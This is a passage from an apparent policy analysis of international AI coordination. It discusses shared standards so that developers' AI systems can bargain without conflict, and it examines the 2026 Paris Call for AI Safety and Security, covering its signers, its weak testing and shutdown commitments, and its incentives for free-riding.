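Developers could agree to train separate but compatible systems, for example with a common welfare function, shared training environments or the same guidelines for high-stakes negotiations. They could also build one system together, which would remove the bargaining between systems but require an agreement on what the joint system should do. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) warns that nations which can't agree on the policy of a jointly owned AI may race to build separate ones, leaving less time for safety. Torges thinks a joint system would probably be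 better for the world but suspects that developers would prefer compatible ones, because merging teams is expensive and common standards need little enforcement.

Such a standard is easier to keep than a pause because a developer that departs from it harms itself. In the three-developer example, a developer that leaves the pause raises its payoff from 5 to 6. But if three systems need a common rule to avoid a damaging conflict, a developer that switches to another rule suffers from the conflict too. Choosing the standard is the difficult part. If one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its choice. In a close race, all of them may commit before they see what the others have done, and if they release new versions repeatedly, each may hold out for the standard it prefers.

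Torges suggests tournaments between laboratories' systems before release, and forums in which developers can negotiate standards and trade concessions on other issues. These steps would help even developers unaware of the bargaining problem, since the tournaments would expose systems that fail to cooperate with unfamiliar ones. But the argument is based on an illustrative game with two developers, which gives little indication of how many developers would take part.

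### Partial membership in the Paris Call

Governments and companies both signed a much weaker agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and the text was open to new supporters. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed. The nine companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

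Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks. The signers thus include two of the leading American developers but not the government that could bind them. Some AI companies had already signed a separate "moral" agreement on self-regulation at the White House in September, according to Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026).

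The signers of the Paris Call promise a common framework for testing advanced models and a public collection of results, and they commit to sharing information about serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose known risks, to maintain ways of shutting down their models and to support independent testing "where appropriate". The declaration sets no deadlines, common risk limits, penalties or minimum number of signers. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the urgently needed outcomes, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

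Signing the Call imposes very little of the cost of 4 in the three-developer example. A company can sign it and keep training at full speed, so its membership is weak evidence of who would join a pause. The absences don't prove free-riding either, because a government may stay out if it objects to the text or prefers another forum. The pattern is consistent with Barrett's finding that agreements attract members more easily when they change little.

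The Call's promises differ in how easily outsiders can benefit from them. Google and Meta can read public test results without signing, but the signers could reserve early warnings about incidents for members. That would give outsiders a reason to join, but it would also keep the warnings from some of the companies and governments best placed to act on them. The signers would therefore be risking part of the protection they wanted.
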